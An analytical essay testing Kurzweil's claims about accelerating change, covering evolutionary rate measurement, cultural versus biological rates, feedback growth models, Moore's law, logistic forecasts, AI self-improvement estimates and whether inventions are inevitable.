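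Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, calculates a rate of change for people's height. His students' generation is about a centimetre taller than his own, a change of 0.005 in the average logarithm of height. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the rate is 0.1 haldanes. If a generation lasts 25 years, the same change is 200 darwins. Better nutrition could explain the change, so Gingerich doesn't claim that evolution caused it. Both units measure the size of a change relative to the time it took, regardless of its cause.

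### Why short intervals give high rates

Dividing a change by the time it took does not, in practice, make short and long records comparable. In 1983 Gingerich showed that evolutionary rates come out higher when researchers measure them over shorter intervals.

A trait with no trend can produce this pattern. The average beak length in a bird population might vary between 10 and 11 millimetres, depending on the seeds available each year. A researcher who compares a year of short beaks with a year of long ones will find a 10 percent difference, however far apart the two years are.

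| Time between the two measurements | Apparent rate (darwins) |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 95,310 |
| 100 years | 953 |
| 10,000 years | 9.5 |
| 1 million years | 0.095 |

The fast changes at the top of the table must eventually slow down or reverse. A beak that grew by 10 percent every century would be longer than the observable universe is wide well before 100,000 years had passed. Rates measured over long intervals don't show the reversals. Stephen Jay Gould, in the title of his 1984 comment on Gingerich's result, called the smooth curve of rates "a psychological and mathematical artifact".

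How steeply the rate falls as the interval lengthens helps distinguish one kind of change from another. If we plot rates against intervals on logarithmic axes, a steady trend gives a flat line, because its rate is the same over any interval. A trait that only fluctuates around an average gives a slope of −1, so an interval ten times as long yields a tenth of the rate. A random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance, gives a slope of −½, so an interval ten times as long yields about a third of the rate.

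Gingerich tried this on a laboratory experiment in which D. S. Falconer bred mice for 23 generations. Falconer selected the heaviest mice in six lines and the lightest in another six, and left six more unselected as controls. The slopes were −0.24 for the heavy lines and −0.15 for the light ones, close to what a steady trend would give. The slope for the controls was −0.84, close to what fluctuation without a trend would give.

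If a computer's capacity doubled every year, its rate of change would be 693,000 darwins whether measured over one year or thirty. Mice being bred for size are similar in this respect. Kurzweil chose the property of computers that engineers work hardest to increase, so a trait under strong selection in one direction would be a fairer biological comparison.

Most traits in the fossil record look more like the control mice. According to *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), fossil rates fall with a slope of −1, which implies that changes over a hundred years are as large as changes over a hundred thousand. Over even longer periods, the slope moves towards −½.

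### Errors that look like evolution

Measurement errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose two bones have the same true length, but a researcher records one as 100 millimetres and the other as 101. If the animals lived a year apart, the error looks like evolution at almost 10,000 darwins. If they lived a million years apart, it looks like evolution at 0.01 darwins, because the same error is divided by a much longer time.

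O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that this explains nearly all of the pattern. They took five collections of published data, two on body size and other physical traits and one each on DNA changes, the formation of new species and recent extinctions. To each they fitted the equation

rate = *h*/*t* + *mt* + *b*

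where *t* is the interval. The first term is the contribution they expect from error, which shrinks as the interval grows. The other two describe an underlying rate that is constant or changes steadily with the interval. Over short intervals, the error term made up most of the rate in all five collections.

They then shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals. A difference between water fleas over one summer might now be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. This should destroy any real relationship between change and time. In the largest collection, 5,886 observations of body size, an equation fitted to the real data explained 86.9 percent of the variation in the rates, and equations fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6 percent of that same variation. Shuffling made a larger difference to the DNA data.

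The test is good evidence that the amount of change in these collections depends very little on the interval. It is weaker evidence that error is the reason, because a beak that really fluctuates between 10 and 11 millimetres would produce the same result. O'Meara and Beaulieu found that rates for the same interval often varied enormously, but they acknowledge that natural variation could cause this scatter as well as error.

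De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, treat measurement error as one of several causes of falling rates. In their simulations, which had no such error, the slope was −½ when traits drifted at random at a constant underlying rate, and −1 over long periods when natural selection held traits near a fixed best value. They conclude that falling rates are almost inevitable and that little can be learned from them alone about how evolution works. They also found no strong support in six data sets for the breaks that would separate three modes of evolution.

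These researchers disagree about the cause, but all advise against simply plotting rates against time. De Lisle and Svensson would plot the amount of change instead. O'Meara and Beaulieu suggest using equal intervals, as researchers do when they compare tree rings. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present.

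### Arrowheads, pots and animals

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, made the first systematic comparison between cultural and biological rates. He collected 573 rates of change in artefacts from archaeological reports, most of them about North America. The traits measured include the length of arrowheads, the thickness of cooking pots, the width of clay pipe stems and the length of Iroquois longhouses. He compared these rates with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. He used darwins because haldanes require standard deviations, which archaeologists often leave out, and a generation time, which is unknown for artefacts.

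Perreault found that cultural rates also depend on the interval, so he fitted a line to each group and compared the lines at the same interval. The percentages in the table are calculated from his rates.

| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 349 | 61 | 42% | 6% |

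Artefacts change about one and a half times as fast as animals over a year, and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. Perreault also calculated the rates per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years. Culture still changed faster in this test, from which he left out the fossils because their generation times are uncertain.

Measurement error could explain some of the gap over one year, since handmade pots vary a good deal and archaeologists may have only a few fragments. It explains the gap over a thousand years less well. Error alone would give a slope of −1, but Perreault's slopes were about −0.8 for animals and −0.6 for artefacts, so changes in artefacts do seem to accumulate.

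We can use his line for animals to roughly correct Kurzweil's comparison. On that line, a rate measured over 100,000 years corresponds to one about 9,000 times higher over a single year. This would raise the brain's 0.12 darwins to about 1,100, still about 600 times lower than the rate for computers. Kurzweil is therefore right that computing capacity has grown much faster than brains, but most of the original six-million-fold difference could come from measuring the two rates over different lengths of time.

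Perreault also found that cultural rates were lower for older artefacts. But fewer objects survive from older periods, so archaeologists have to measure change over longer intervals, which lowers the measured rates. He concludes that this at least partly explains why cultural change seems to speed up towards the present. A similar problem affects the milestone graph, although Perreault's data are careful measurements of real objects.

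Perreault's figures can't safely be extended to culture as a whole. When a style of pottery changes abruptly, an archaeologist often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people moved in. Perreault included only cases with evidence of continuity, so he may have missed the fastest cultural changes. He also doubts how far his results apply to institutions, social norms or modern information technology. And because he counted changes in either direction, pottery that became thicker and then thinner again counts as having changed twice, even if it didn't improve.

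### Songs, cars and finches

A team that included Ben Lambert and the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi reached a different answer in "The Pace of Modern Culture" (2020). Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists the data:

- 17,094 songs from the American Billboard Hot 100 chart, 1960 to 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950 to 2010
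- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960 to 2008

The researchers tracked many traits in each group, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the topics of novels and articles. They calculated how fast the traits changed in haldanes and did the same for wild animals, including Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. Biologists had studied these animals for decades in the hope of seeing evolution happen. The cultural and biological records therefore cover broadly similar lengths of time, which largely avoids the problem of mismatched intervals.

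Modern culture changed at about the same pace as the animals. Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) quotes Leroi's summary: "The songs may change, but the music stays the same." For example, guitar rock goes out of fashion and comes back, and medical articles often have the same main topics as those of fifty years earlier. Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly* quotes the researchers attributing the lack of long-term change to "some constraining force". Leroi thinks this is because people like what is familiar, with only a moderate amount of novelty.

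The length of the records doesn't explain why Perreault found culture to be faster. Over fifty years, his trend lines give a change of about 11 percent for artefacts and about 3 percent for animals, so culture would still be about three times as fast. The choice of animals matters more. Perreault used a broad collection, while Lambert's team chose famous cases of rapid evolution, which their paper describes as close to the upper limit for living things. The two studies also looked at different parts of culture, and we can't infer from the work on arrowheads how fast the sound of pop music should change.

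Perreault also objected, in an interview with Inside Science, that the animals in the 2020 study have generations of about a year. He thinks we should ask how fast a species with generations as long as ours would evolve. Leroi replied that a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, and that a year is a reasonable time for those to appear.

The choice of generation length makes a large difference to a rate in haldanes. Suppose that some feature of pop songs shifts by half a standard deviation in fifty years. The rate is 0.01 haldanes with a generation of one year, and 0.25 with a human generation of 25 years. Leroi's choice makes sense for studying how songs descend from songs, and Perreault's for studying how much culture helps people to adapt. Leroi agrees that even the slowest of the cultural objects changes faster than human biology.

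Lambert's team had no data on computers or mobile phones, and Leroi expects that computers evolve very fast compared with animals. The study therefore doesn't contradict Kurzweil's figures for computing. But it makes those figures harder to treat as typical of culture, or even of technology, because cars changed at about the same pace as finches.

### Equal speed without a common cause

A researcher would have to measure the same trait over equal intervals in successive periods to show that culture or technology is speeding up. The number of inventions also depends on the size of the population. *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, which argues that evolution accelerates, accepts that recent history may contain more innovations simply because there are more innovators. If every million people produce one notable invention a year, a world of eight billion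 produces eight times as many as a world of one billion, even though nobody has become more inventive.

Even if biological and cultural rates matched perfectly, that would not support premise 1, that biological and cultural change are one kind of process. A stalagmite that grows from 100 to 110 centimetres in a century changes at 953 darwins, the same rate as a bone that grows by 10 percent in that time. The stalagmite grows because dripping water leaves minerals behind, and it has no offspring to inherit its height. A difference in rates wouldn't refute the premise either, since bacteria evolve much faster than elephants and natural selection acts on both.

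Comparing rates over many intervals gives more information than comparing them over one, but it doesn't identify the cause. De Lisle and Svensson found in simulations that selection towards a moving target could give the same slope as random drift, which involves no selection.

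## Whether such a process must speed up

The second premise is that any process that builds on its own products speeds up. Kurzweil argues for it mathematically in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. His equations describe computers, but he writes that similar formulas apply to other aspects of evolution, especially information technologies.

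### Kurzweil's equations

The model has two main quantities. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and *V* is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. Kurzweil assumes that computers improve in proportion to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Here d*W*/d*t* is the rate at which knowledge grows, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives

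d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*.

Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If *c*₁*c*₂ is 0.1 per year, knowledge grows by about 10 percent a year and doubles about every seven years.

Kurzweil then adds resources. He assumes that the resources people devote to computation, *N*, also grow exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to *N* as well as to *V*. With *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), the solution is

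*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) e^(*c*₄*t*)],

where *W*₀ is a constant. This is double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. If resources double every twenty years, a doubling time of seven years falls to three and a half after twenty years and to less than two after forty. The curve is faster than an exponential but still finite at every date. Kurzweil thinks it fits the record of computing, which by his figures doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. (The sixteen months he gives in his 2024 book point the other way.)

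The algebra is sound, but the results come almost directly from the assumptions. Kurzweil assumes the exponential growth of resources rather than deriving it. He also assumes that the feedback is proportional, and calls this conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed will together quadruple it.

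The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already tried the stronger assumption that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people alone add to knowledge, at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially. Once computers do the research, their speed reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec conceded that the assumption was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he assumed instead that speed (*V*) was only proportional to knowledge (*W*), growth was merely exponential. When he let the number of computers grow with knowledge too, so that total computing power rose as *W*², growth again reached infinity at a finite date.

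### What the exponent decides

These cases differ in one number, the exponent φ (phi) in the equation

d*W*/d*t* = *W*^φ.

A 1 percent increase in knowledge raises the output of new knowledge by about φ percent. If *W* starts at 1, the solution is *W* = e^*t* when φ is 1, and otherwise

*W* = [1 + (1 − φ)*t*]^(1/(1 − φ)).

| φ | *W* at *t* = 10 | Time to go from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
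|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | about 22,000 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | infinite at *t* = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Every row except the first has feedback, but knowledge reaches 36 in one and becomes infinite in another. With φ at 0.5, the process speeds up in absolute terms, from adding one unit of knowledge per unit of time at the start to adding six by *t* = 10. In percentage terms it slows down, and each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. Kurzweil's claim that order grows exponentially therefore requires φ to be at least 1.

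In his appendix, he notes that exponents above 1 make knowledge infinite at a finite date, but he sets them aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem finite. He doesn't consider exponents below 1 because he assumes that knowledge grows at least in proportion to what people know, which is the point in dispute. Earlier discoveries raise φ by supplying better tools, but they also lower it by using up the easy problems. The balance may differ between fields, and a young field may have an exponent above 1 that later falls.

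### Bess's shrinking steps

Bess's attempt to reduce Kurzweil's forecast to absurdity, in which each portion of progress (twenty years' worth at the pace of 2000) takes half as long as the last, confuses two rows of this table. His steps never add up to more than 28 years, just as the doublings when φ is 2 never add up to more than 1. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil says, the progress made *t* years after 2000, measured in years at the pace of 2000, is

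(10 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/10) − 1).

This reaches 20 after 12.5 years, 40 after 19.2, 60 after 23.7 and 80 after 27.1, so the steps between these levels take 6.7, 4.5 and 3.4 years.

| Portion of progress | Bess's series | Rate doubling every decade |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| Second | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| Third | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Fourth | 1.75 years | 3.4 years |
| Fifteenth | about 8 hours | about 11 months |

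The first two steps are nearly the same in both columns, so Kurzweil's "fourteen, then seven" fits either rule. After that, the steps in the last column shrink much more slowly. Step number *n* takes roughly 14.4/*n* years, and the sum of such a series grows without limit, so the steps never converge on a date.

Bess's objection still holds in a weaker form. If the rate of progress kept doubling every decade, twenty years' worth of progress would fit into eight hours by about 2144, not by 2027 as in his series. Bess accepts that exponential patterns can hold for a while in particular fields, as with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. His point that real doublings exhaust whatever they depend on doesn't rely on the faulty series. It counts against an endless exponential, but doesn't show whether the doubling would stop before or after 2045.

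### Stasis and loss

Kurzweil states his law for every evolutionary process, so any long period without acceleration is evidence against it. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most fossil species change little over millions of years, and that most change happens in short episodes when new species form. Horseshoe crabs still look much like relatives that lived more than 400 million years ago. Throughout that time they have had DNA and a settled body plan, the two inventions Kurzweil credits with speeding up later evolution.

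He could reply that the law describes the leading edge of evolution, not every lineage. The horseshoe crab would then not be a counterexample. But we can identify the leading edge only in hindsight, and someone who always follows the lineage that changed most recently will always find change.

Early technology has a similar case. The Acheulean handaxe, a teardrop-shaped stone tool, appeared in Africa about 1.75 million years ago, and toolmakers were still making recognizably similar ones about 200,000 years ago. The design did change, and many later handaxes are thinner and more symmetrical. But if toolmaking knowledge had doubled only once every 100,000 years, it would have grown more than 30,000-fold over that period, and the surviving tools show no sign of growth on that scale. A defender of the law can reply that growth was even slower at first, as it would be on a double exponential.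 But if the early rate can be as low as the evidence requires, no period of stasis could count against the law. Some archaeologists suspect that genes partly determined the handaxe's shape, which would make it weaker evidence about culture.

Knowledge can also shrink. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia some ten to twelve thousand years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish bones in the island's older sites but not in its more recent ones. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the islanders lost skills because their population was too small. In his model, learners copy the most skilled person and usually do slightly worse, but occasionally do better. If each learner has one chance in a thousand of surpassing the teacher, somebody among 5,000 learners almost always will. Among 100 learners, it happens in about one generation in ten, and skill declines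 in the others.

Critics such as Dwight Read reply that the Tasmanians' tools suited their circumstances. On this view, the Tasmanians may have chosen to stop fishing because other sources gave them more food for the same effort, rather than because they had lost the skill. The Tasmanian record alone therefore isn't enough to show that a society's accumulated knowledge can shrink.

Loss of knowledge can stop growth even in a process that builds on its own products. If φ is 0.5 and people forget a tenth of their knowledge in each unit of time, *W* rises towards 100 but no further, because at that level they forget as much as they discover.

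### The effort behind Moore's law

Computer chips should be the best case for Kurzweil's model, since engineers use computers to design them. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that successive doublings took more and more research. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), cites their estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Keeping the same pace therefore took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years.

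These figures give a rough value of φ if we assume that discoveries rise in proportion to research effort. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If φ were 0.8, each doubling would become about twenty times as hard over that range, which is close to the eighteen-fold rise. The feedback was therefore strong but slightly too weak to sustain exponential growth by itself. At the 2014 level of technology, a research force the size of the one in 1971 would have needed about 36 years to achieve a doubling that actually took two.

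The constant doubling time contradicts Kurzweil's second equation, but the extra effort doesn't, because the equation allows for growing resources. In the equation, the growth rate rises in proportion to resources, so an eighteen-fold increase in resources should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. Kurzweil prefers to measure calculations per dollar, which improved faster than transistor counts, but even in his figures the doubling time fell only threefold in a century.

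Returns on research have also fallen outside the chip industry. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. He reports that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

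Kurzweil replies that signs of exhaustion belong to one technique at a time, and that successive S-curves join into one exponential. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a set of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his book, counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technique in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and expects three-dimensional computing to be the sixth. He expects successors partly because, as a technique matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money flows towards it.

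That is a good reason to expect more S-curves, but it doesn't determine their size or timing. Suppose each new technique improves performance tenfold. If each takes ten years, performance rises a thousandfold in thirty years and growth stays exponential. If they take ten, twenty and forty years, the same gain takes seventy years, and growth slows even though every S-curve had a successor. Five techniques in a row are evidence about computing, but no comparable successor arrived in transport, where nobody beat Apollo 10's speed for half a century.

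### Modis's forecasts

Theodore Modis, who collected most of the milestones on Kurzweil's graph, thinks the whole series is one S-curve. In a review of *The Singularity Is Near*, Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, argues that everything that grows in nature follows a logistic curve:

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*(1 − *W*/*M*)

*M* is a ceiling and *k* is a constant. When *W* is 1 percent of the ceiling, it grows at 99 percent of the rate it would have without one, so the curve looks exponential. By the time *W* reaches half the ceiling, it grows at only half the rate it would have without one. An exponential record is therefore poor evidence of an exponential future, and the ceiling is very hard to find in advance. Modis puts the ceiling for world population at 9 billion, while the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

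Modis tries to find the ceiling for technology from Kurzweil's "knee", the point where growth seems to take off. For world population, American oil production and transistor numbers, he places the knee at 3 to 28 percent of the ceiling. If Kurzweil is right that technology is now at its knee, less than a hundredfold growth should remain. But this method can't locate a ceiling, because an exponential has no real knee, as Modis shows in the same review.

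Modis's dated forecasts are easier to check. In 2002 he fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to his canonical milestones, the last of which was the Internet in 1995. The exponential put the next milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and the logistic put the next one around 2033. In 2020 he scored these forecasts himself. He found that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared, and counted this as confirmation that no Singularity was coming. Modis (2022) still expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

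Modis then revised the list. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone about as important as the Internet and expects the next one in 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the arrival of AI to 2023, ten years before the logistic forecast and fifteen years after the first date in the exponential forecast. The exponential forecast has done worse, since it predicted three milestones by 2018. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and the logistic date of 2033 was dropped from the forecast before anyone could test it.

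The slowdown hasn't appeared in Modis's data either. In the 2026 list, the last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. He assumes that all milestones matter equally and that each adds complexity in inverse proportion to the gap that follows it. He fits a bell-shaped curve to the values for the first thirteen, and its peak falls between the Internet and AI. The value for the Internet depends on the date he gives AI, and the value for AI depends on a milestone that hasn't happened yet. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years and complexity would still be climbing steeply.

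Researchers are having the same argument about AI. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports that their capabilities have grown exponentially since 2019. *Position*, a 2026 paper that disputes this, fits an S-curve to METR's data and estimates that growth has already begun to slow. In May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* put a forecast of this kind first in a list of failed predictions of levelling off. Official forecasts of solar power came second. Each year they predicted that installations would level off, but installations kept growing at the same rate. Growth must stop at some point, but people have a poor record of predicting that point from the curve alone.

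### AI that helps to build AI

Thorstad mainly argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which means that φ is at least 1. Chalmers supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed no such thing. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the proportion will hold through many rounds of improvement.

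He gives five reasons for doubt. The claim is extraordinary and needs strong evidence. Ideas become harder to find, as with chips and drugs. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of it without limit but not the last tenth, it can become at most ten times faster. Energy, money and the size of atoms also set limits. Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

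The last reason is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The reasons about ideas and bottlenecks don't depend on the scale in this way, but we would still need measurements to tell whether AI could supply extra research effort faster than the problems get harder.

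Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Adding the strengths of the two loops gives a number that works like φ. Below 1, progress fizzles out; at 1, it is exponential; and above 1, it accelerates even without growth in human researchers or computing power.

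Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Gaining one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, and they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them about four times as productive, after the models' scores rose by roughly 16 points. That is a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

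The margin is small. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculate. They also warn that AI may speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check, in which case the acceleration would end once the other parts became bottlenecks.

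The speed of progress isn't enough to establish whether feedback is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which this happens only when feedback outpaces the rising difficulty of research. AI development could cross that threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also be very fast without crossing it. Chips, for example, improved three-million-fold despite an exponent of about 0.8, which is below the threshold, because the industry kept adding researchers.

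## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring researchers, so Kurzweil's forecast needs a reason to think that people will go on doing such work. Premise 4 fills the gap by claiming that the acceleration will continue whatever anyone chooses. In other words, it is inevitable. But people who call a technology inevitable may be making any of five claims:

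1. Somebody will invent some version of it sooner or later.
2. It will arrive at about a certain date.
3. It will take a certain form.
4. Most people or countries will use it.
5. Its effects on society are fixed.

Most of the evidence for inevitability concerns invention, which is the weakest of these claims.

### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Kelly (2010) adds in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, that at least three other people had made working models years earlier. If Bell had never lived, somebody else would almost certainly have invented a telephone.

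It is less certain that the telephone had to arrive when it did. Antonio Meucci, an Italian immigrant and one of the earlier inventors, had a device he called the teletrofono by 1860. Kelly reports that poverty, poor English and a lack of business sense kept him from renewing his claim in 1874. Historians disagree about how well the teletrofono worked, but if Kelly is right about it, a richer Meucci might have sold telephones a decade before Bell.

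The telephone could also have taken other forms. Bell's first successful transmitter used a wire that moved in a liquid, but manufacturers soon switched to carbon transmitters. From 1893, subscribers to Telefon Hírmondó in Budapest listened to news and concerts over a telephone line, much as people later listened to the radio.

The invention of the telephone did not guarantee its wide use. Gray's patent attorney advised him that it was not worth serious attention. By 1914, more than thirty years after telephones reached both countries, the United States had about one for every ten people, while France had fewer than one for every hundred.

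The social effects varied as well. American telephone companies at first promoted the telephone for business and discouraged chatting, which later became one of its main uses. Neighbours could listen to each other's calls on rural party lines, where several households shared a wire, but not on private lines. The telephone's effect on privacy therefore depended partly on how a company had laid out its network.

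Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. The fact that the telephone had several inventors supports the claim about how technology develops, at least for the general idea of a telephone, but it isn't evidence for the claim about society.

### Inventions with several inventors

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, in most cases the independent inventions came within the same decade. The steamboat had five claimants, and at least six people claimed to have put electric motors on railways. "Given the railroad and electric motors," Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric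 railroad inevitable?"

The sociologist Robert Merton took up the subject about forty years later. By 1961 he had found 261 examples of multiple discovery, according to (Roughly) Daily, and had noticed that people had been arriving at the idea itself independently since at least the early nineteenth century. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

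Merton also thought that even when only one person is credited with a discovery, someone else would usually have made it. Researchers who learn that somebody has beaten them tend to drop the work, so their unfinished versions go unrecorded. Kelly cites surveys that support Merton's view. Of 1,718 American scientists questioned in 1974, 62 percent believed that somebody had anticipated their work at least once, and 64 percent of 203 British high-energy physicists reported the same. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they are too common to dismiss.

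Independent inventions of the same thing are good evidence that inventors are replaceable, but weaker evidence that inventions are certain. Merton's second condition, that enough investigators focus on the problem, leaves room for choice. They may turn to a problem because their science has reached it, or because a government or company pays them to.

The statistics of multiple discovery also allow for ideas that nobody finds. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that raindrops make on paving stones when each drop lands at random. If an average of one drop falls on each stone, about 37 percent of the stones get no drop, 37 percent get one, and 26 percent get two or more. If ideas within reach are like the stones and discoverers like the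 drops, then many ideas have several discoverers while more than a third have none. Nobody can list the ideas that everyone missed, so a catalogue of multiple discoveries can't show how many there are. A later generation may find them, but they will still have arrived later than expected.

### What counts as the same invention

The number of inventors depends on how broadly we describe the invention. Kelly cites a history that lists 23 people who made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. They used different filaments, wires, bases and strengths of current. All of them made a wire that glows when electricity passes through it, but very few made a lamp with a thin, high-resistance filament, designed so that one power station could light many homes cheaply.

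Kelly accepts this, and compares the general idea of a light bulb to a body plan in biology and each actual bulb to a species. In his view only the general idea is inevitable, and an invention becomes less predictable as its details become more specific. He illustrates this with rough numbers from the inventor Danny Hillis:

| Stage | People who reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Think of the possibility | 10,000 | Use electricity for lighting |
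| See how it might work | 1,000 | A glowing wire in a sealed bulb |
| Work out the details | 100 | Tungsten, a vacuum pump |
| Build a reliable device | 10 | Prototypes by Swan, Edison and others |
| Get the world to adopt it | 1 | Edison's bulb and electrical system |

Kelly concludes from this that somebody was 100 percent likely to make the light bulb catch on, though it was unlikely to be Edison. But the table starts from an invention that succeeded. A table for an idea that never caught on would have a zero in the last row, and its upper rows might look the same.

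Secret research during the Second World War provides a better test than patents do, because the teams could not easily copy one another. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently derived the four-factor formula, which is used to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. But they all started from the discovery of nuclear fission, which German chemists had published in early 1939. The formula was therefore close to inevitable at that time, but how people used it was not. Four of the teams treated it as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built a bomb.

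Business interests can also determine the form a technology takes. Refrigerators can run on gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the use of electric motors in household models to the power industry's influence over consumers decades ago.

### The parallel with convergent evolution

Kelly argues that technology, like life, repeatedly converges on the same solutions. Vertebrates and octopuses independently evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo developed the blowgun separately, and in both places they pad the dart with fibre and tip it with a poison that doesn't taint the meat. They even aim in the same odd way, holding the tube with both hands near the mouth, moving the far end in small circles, and blowing as it crosses the target.

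Kelly also tested whether inventions come in the same order in different places. He used a list of 53 prehistoric innovations that the archaeologist John Troeng had traced to separate origins in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia combined. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the similarity between the three regions was 0.93. It was 0.85 when Kelly included the Americas, where people had made 22 of the 53 innovations.

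Some of this agreement is unsurprising: people need thread before they can weave cloth, for example. But rock art also came before sewing in every region, and pottery before metalwork, for no obvious reason. The list includes only innovations that appeared in all three regions, so it can't show how many appeared in one and never in the others, or whether people made much use of the ones it includes. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no carts there, probably because people had no horses or oxen to pull them.

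Experiments on bacteria also give the parallel only partial support. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and on the same food. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells, so in these respects evolution repeated itself. The flasks also contained citrate, which this species normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to eat it, after more than 31,000 generations.

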